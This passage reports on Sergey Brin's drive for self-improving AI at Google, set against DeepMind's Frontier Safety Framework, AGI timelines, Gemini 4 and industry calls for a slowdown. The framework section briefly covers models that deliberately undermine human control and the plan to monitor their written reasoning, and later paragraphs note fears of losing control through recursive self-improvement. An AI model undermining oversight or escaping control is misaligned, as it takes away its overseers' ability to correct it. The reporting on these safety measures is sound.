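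The tightening came in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a policy for the most dangerous abilities that future models might have. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra protections could pose a severe risk. These cover help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, and the automation of AI research. Google said it would regularly test its strongest models for signs that one was approaching a critical level. A model that reached one would go on general release only after an internal body had accepted a "safety case", a written argument that the protections were good enough. If no adequate protection existed, the company might pause release or even further development. A separate, more exploratory part dealt with models that deliberately undermine human control, and proposed automated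 monitoring of their written reasoning.

The entries on AI research bear directly on Brin's memo. A model reaches the lower threshold if it speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to double the 2020 to 2024 rate. It reaches the higher one if it can "fully automate" AI research and development at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind recommended its strictest security for a model at the higher threshold, level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, because anyone who stole it and had enough computers could quickly build far more powerful systems. The company wrote that the result "could be catastrophic" if no defence existed.

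In the same month, the laboratory described self-improving AI as a severe risk, and Brin, one of Google's controlling shareholders, told its staff that self-improving AI was the way to win. The two documents don't strictly conflict. A company can race to build a capability and still secure it carefully once it exists, and a memo about productivity doesn't have to repeat every policy. But Brin put "code matters most" at the top of his list and gave no hint that self-improving AI needed special handling, although his colleagues had just said that it did in an eight-page document.

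Brin's name appears in neither announcement. Hassabis and Manyika signed the post on the AI Principles, and the framework credits 47 people at Google as authors, leaders or contributors, including Hassabis and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The argument for the new AI Principles resembles Brin's 2018 defence of Google's military work, but many other executives had come to share that view by 2025, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced the change. As a founder on the board, he could still have approved or objected to either document without any public record of it.

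The framework also has an escape clause that readers of Brin's memo will recognise. Google DeepMind wrote that some protections do little good unless every leading company adopts them, and that its own adoption "may depend on" whether others do the same. This is sound reasoning, since securing a model in one laboratory won't help much if a similar model is left unsecured in another. But it also gives Google a reason to skip protections when a rival does.

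## When does Brin expect AGI, and how is he trying to get there?

On 20 May 2025, three months after Brin told the Gemini team that the final race to AGI was on, Alex Kantrowitz asked at I/O whether AGI would come before or after 2030. According to Singju Post's transcript, Brin complained that this was a fine line, then answered, "I'm going to say before." Hassabis said "just after". Brin joked that he could simply ask for AGI, while Hassabis had to deliver it.

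Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* reported that Brin had chosen just before 2030, which makes him and Hassabis sound a few months apart. In the transcript, only Hassabis said "just", so Brin's answer covers any date before 2030.

Brin's answer is a thin forecast, because he chose between two options and gave no probability or reasons. A moment earlier, when Kantrowitz asked what the web would look like in ten years, Brin had said he didn't think anyone knew what the world would look like by then. Hassabis's answer has a little more support, because he had already said that AGI was five to ten years away and might need one or two more breakthroughs.

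### What each man meant by AGI

Hassabis defined AGI as a system that can do everything the human brain has shown itself able to do, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He thought a system that could do what a typical person can do would matter a great deal for the economy but should have another name. He also wanted AGI to be so consistent that a team of experts would need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw, whereas in 2025 anyone could find one in a chatbot within minutes.

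Brin called AGI "kind of a spectrum" and not completely precise. His February memo had tied it to the moment when AI improves itself, and by June 2026 he was using self-improvement as his definition.

So both men could turn out to be right. Suppose that in 2028 a model takes over building its successor but still makes simple mistakes that a patient non-expert could find. Brin could say that AGI had arrived before 2030, while Hassabis could say that it hadn't arrived yet. Brin would be clearly wrong if people were still doing an essential part of AI research at the start of 2030. Hassabis would be clearly wrong if a system passed his two-month test before then, or if none had passed it by, say, 2040.

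Brin also said that day that Google fully intended Gemini to be "the very first AGI", which is a goal rather than a forecast. Google could miss this goal even if Brin's date is right, or meet it even if his date is wrong. For example, if Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, builds AGI in 2028, Brin will be right about the date but Google will have missed its goal. A founder has reasons to announce such a goal whatever he thinks of the odds, and many of the Gemini team were in the front row. Brin had also said a few minutes earlier that several developers might reach the AGI range at roughly the same time, which would make it hard to say who was first.

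The two men's underlying disagreement may be about self-improvement. Kantrowitz brought up AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs better algorithms and had improved the training of language models, and asked Hassabis whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. "No, not an uncontrolled one," Hassabis replied. He agreed that a self-improvement loop could speed up progress, and he cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go from scratch in less than a day. But those games are well described, and he thought it remained to be seen whether the method would work in the messier real world. Brin had told his staff that self-improvement was how AGI would happen. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development will tend to predict an earlier date, although neither man explained his answer this way.

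A year later, Hassabis's estimate had barely changed. In an interview transcribed as StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, which was online by May 2026, he put his timeline at "2030 or something like this". That could include 2029, so it is compatible with Brin's answer. He still thought AGI would need continual learning (learning after training), long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory, and he considered all of them unsolved.

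### The AGI House session of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 Brin returned to the AGI House to open a Google DeepMind event and took questions from the audience. Three of his answers made headlines. The session's transcript, titled *Sergey Brin* like the Davos one, supports some of that coverage better than the rest.

According to the summary published with the transcript, Brin thought the transformer could be enough to reach AGI, with modifications. This sounds more confident than Hassabis's talk of one or two missing breakthroughs, but whether it is depends on what counts as a modification. Models that reason before they answer are still transformers, and Hassabis had suggested at I/O that such reasoning might be part of a breakthrough.

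It is less clear whether Brin thinks AGI requires dealing with the physical world. Liang (2026), in *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, attributes that view to him, but also reports that he described a growing debate over the definition of AGI. In the summary of the session, Brin defines AGI as AI that can improve itself, and acknowledges that other people use a broader definition that requires it to deal with the physical world. On that account, the physical world is the missing piece under the broader definition, but Brin's own definition doesn't require it.

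Brin's answer about what comes after AGI was also reported without its context. Montti (2026), in *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*, reported that Brin had no idea what comes next. The questioner had asked what Google's next big bet would be once the problem of intelligence was solved. Brin described the web, mobile phones and AI as successive waves of the industry, and said that if you could name the next one, you would "have a fantastic company on your hands". He was talking about business, not about what AGI would do to the world. He had come closer to that subject at I/O, where he said it was very hard to foresee what happens after somebody reaches AGI.

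Another member of the audience proposed that superintelligence means being able to solve NP-complete problems quickly. These are problems, such as planning a salesman's route through many cities, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Brin said most computer scientists believe no such method exists, and if they are right, being "a super smart AI" won't help. He thought superintelligence meant being smarter than people.

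In an answer about how to write prompts, Brin said that even Google's own staff "don't know exactly where the edges are" of what Gemini can do. His example was researchers' discovery some years ago that telling a model to think step by step made it much better at solving problems. The idea struck him as "the dumbest thing ever" until it worked. This matters for safety because a developer who can miss a useful ability for that long can presumably miss a dangerous one too.

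According to the summary, Brin also argued that people will keep excelling at things after AI surpasses them, as they have at chess and Go. That is true of games, which people play for their own sake, but it's less reassuring for accountants, whose clients pay them for the finished work.

### The push on coding

At the same session Brin admitted that Google had been late to focus on coding. He had spent much of the spring trying to fix this.

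The competition was over coding agents, which carry out whole programming jobs, such as finding a bug, changing several files and running the tests. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models. The Information also reported that DeepMind's own researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better than Gemini, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. A single unnamed source said that Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved with the team.

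The Information also quoted a memo in which Brin told DeepMind staff that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents for complex ...". The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* repeated the line. In his 2025 memo, Brin had only urged people to use Google's AI for their own work. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026), citing unnamed current and former employees and executives, described similar anxiety among Google's leaders and an effort to unite some of the company's scattered coding projects.

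Longport's *Anthropic Closes In* reports that Claude wrote nearly 100% of Anthropic's code, while AI wrote only about 50% of Google's. These figures are a poor measure of which model was better, because Google has a vast amount of old software and its own unusual tools, and companies may count AI-written code differently. But they are some evidence that Anthropic's engineers had handed over more of their work to AI.

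Brin saw coding as a step toward AI that improves itself, as he had in the 2025 memo, and not only as a way to make money from businesses. Google was now emphasizing models for internal use more, and it had to train them on its own code.

The plan also fits Brin's guess at I/O that better algorithms would matter more to AI's progress than more computing power. He compared this with simulations of gravity between stars and planets, where he said better algorithms had brought bigger gains than even Moore's Law. If he is right, an AI that can invent better training methods would help more than another data centre. But researchers have to test new methods in training runs, which need the same scarce chips.

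Brin also addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall in April and urged DeepMind to move faster, according to one unnamed person cited in Cai's Reuters report. Anthropic had just pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. Cai, who drew on seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, also cites one unnamed source who said Brin was using his implicit power as co-founder to move resources toward recursive self-improvement. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement and did not make him available for an interview.

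The claim about who gets Google's chips rests on a single anonymous source, which is weak support, but other reporting gives it some backing. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Business Insider reported in September that Brin's influence over Gemini had grown because he could cut through the bureaucracy of a 200,000-person company and secure resources. Brin has been open about his aim, so only the details of how he pursues it inside Google depend on anonymous accounts. At the AGI House, according to the summary, he called himself a "rabble rouser" who pushed Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team, and he said self-improvement was the key to AGI.

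### Kavukcuoglu replaces Hassabis

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping aside as head of Google DeepMind to become chair, with fewer management duties, and that his deputy, Kavukcuoglu, would replace him. Jeff Dean left to found a startup with Oriol Vinyals. The two had been Gemini's original technical leads. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day.

The change was smaller for Gemini than it looked. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said Hassabis had handed day-to-day management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to California in 2025 to become Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products. The August change gave him the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, a Google spokesperson confirmed.

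The only evidence that Brin arranged the change is that one source told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. The change did suit Brin, because it gave DeepMind to a man who was already working with him on coding. Three sources said that some staff under the departing leaders still had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to Gemini. But Pichai had his own reasons to want one person in charge of both the models and the products, and Google Cloud's leaders hoped that Kavukcuoglu would settle their disputes with DeepMind over chips.

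The change matters for safety because Hassabis was the one at I/O who brought up building AGI safely and ruled out an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. As chair, he will focus on how AI could advance science and change society. He can still argue for caution, but he no longer makes the decisions.

### Has self-improvement started?

In October 2026 Google published a roundtable about the making of Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship model. According to 凤凰网科技's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story, Brin said Google was starting down the path of a self-improvement loop, with researchers and models now building the next version together. As evidence, he cited the Flash models released before Gemini 4. He said Google would already be several models further on by the time people saw the video about Argon. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on Gemini self-improvement,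 wrote that post-training teams had begun asking for time on Argon instead of raw chips.

Kavukcuoglu made a similar claim to the Financial Times in November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he credited self-improvement with much of the gain in quality and with the pace of the Gemini 4 releases, in which four models came out between 13 October and 18 November. AI now helps design the models, tune their settings, produce training data and find bugs. He did not claim that the process ran by itself, and said people would keep overseeing it.

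Both men have an incentive to say that the strategy is working, and the burst of releases is weaker evidence than it seems. Google had delayed its flagship by two months, so some of those models may already have been waiting for release. More chips or better management could also have sped things up. Still, capable coding agents probably make some difference in a laboratory full of programmers, and Jain's remark about Argon describes a change in what researchers ask for.

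Brin's definition of AGI needs to specify how much human help is allowed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) judged in August that no company had achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's safety report on Argon said that agents wrote most of the code in its live systems, but that a person had to review every change before it went in. If a model that improves itself with people's help counts as AGI, Gemini 4 arguably qualifies and Brin won his bet with Hassabis more than three years early. He has not claimed that, so he presumably means a model that needs much less help.

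### Google's place in the race

Google's position changed several times in a year. Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025. The next month Brin told students at Stanford that Google's long investment in neural networks, its own chips and its data centres gave it an advantage, because "very few have that scale". New models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon put Google behind again. Two of Cai's sources said this was partly because a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left areas such as coding short of resources. Google did have the advantage Brin described, but it also has to run search, a cloud business and the Gemini chatbot on those chips.

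By summer, Google DeepMind's outlook was poor. Fortune's *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (2026) covered a run of departures in June. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis said Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026) mentioned that judgment in November.

The turning point was Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. Google opened it to everyone two weeks later. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays. Oreskovic (2026) had a more favourable headline, *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable model so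 far, followed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some independent evaluators rated it highly.

Google is back among the leaders, and SemiAnalysis dismissed it too soon. Google may not stay there, since it lost its last lead within months. Brin told the AGI House in June that people exaggerated his part in Gemini's momentum. Gemini had less momentum then, but he was probably right, because hundreds of people build these models.

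### The calls for a slowdown

While Google was catching up, some of its rivals' leaders were asking everyone to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call, according to the Axios story *AI leaders beg* of December 2026. That month's warnings from AI researchers centred on recursive self-improvement, which they feared could lead to people losing control if there weren't enough safeguards.

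No statement by Brin on these calls has turned up, though he may have made one. He was excited about self-improvement in October, a month after the warnings, but his remarks then don't show whether he would accept a slowdown that also bound Google's rivals.
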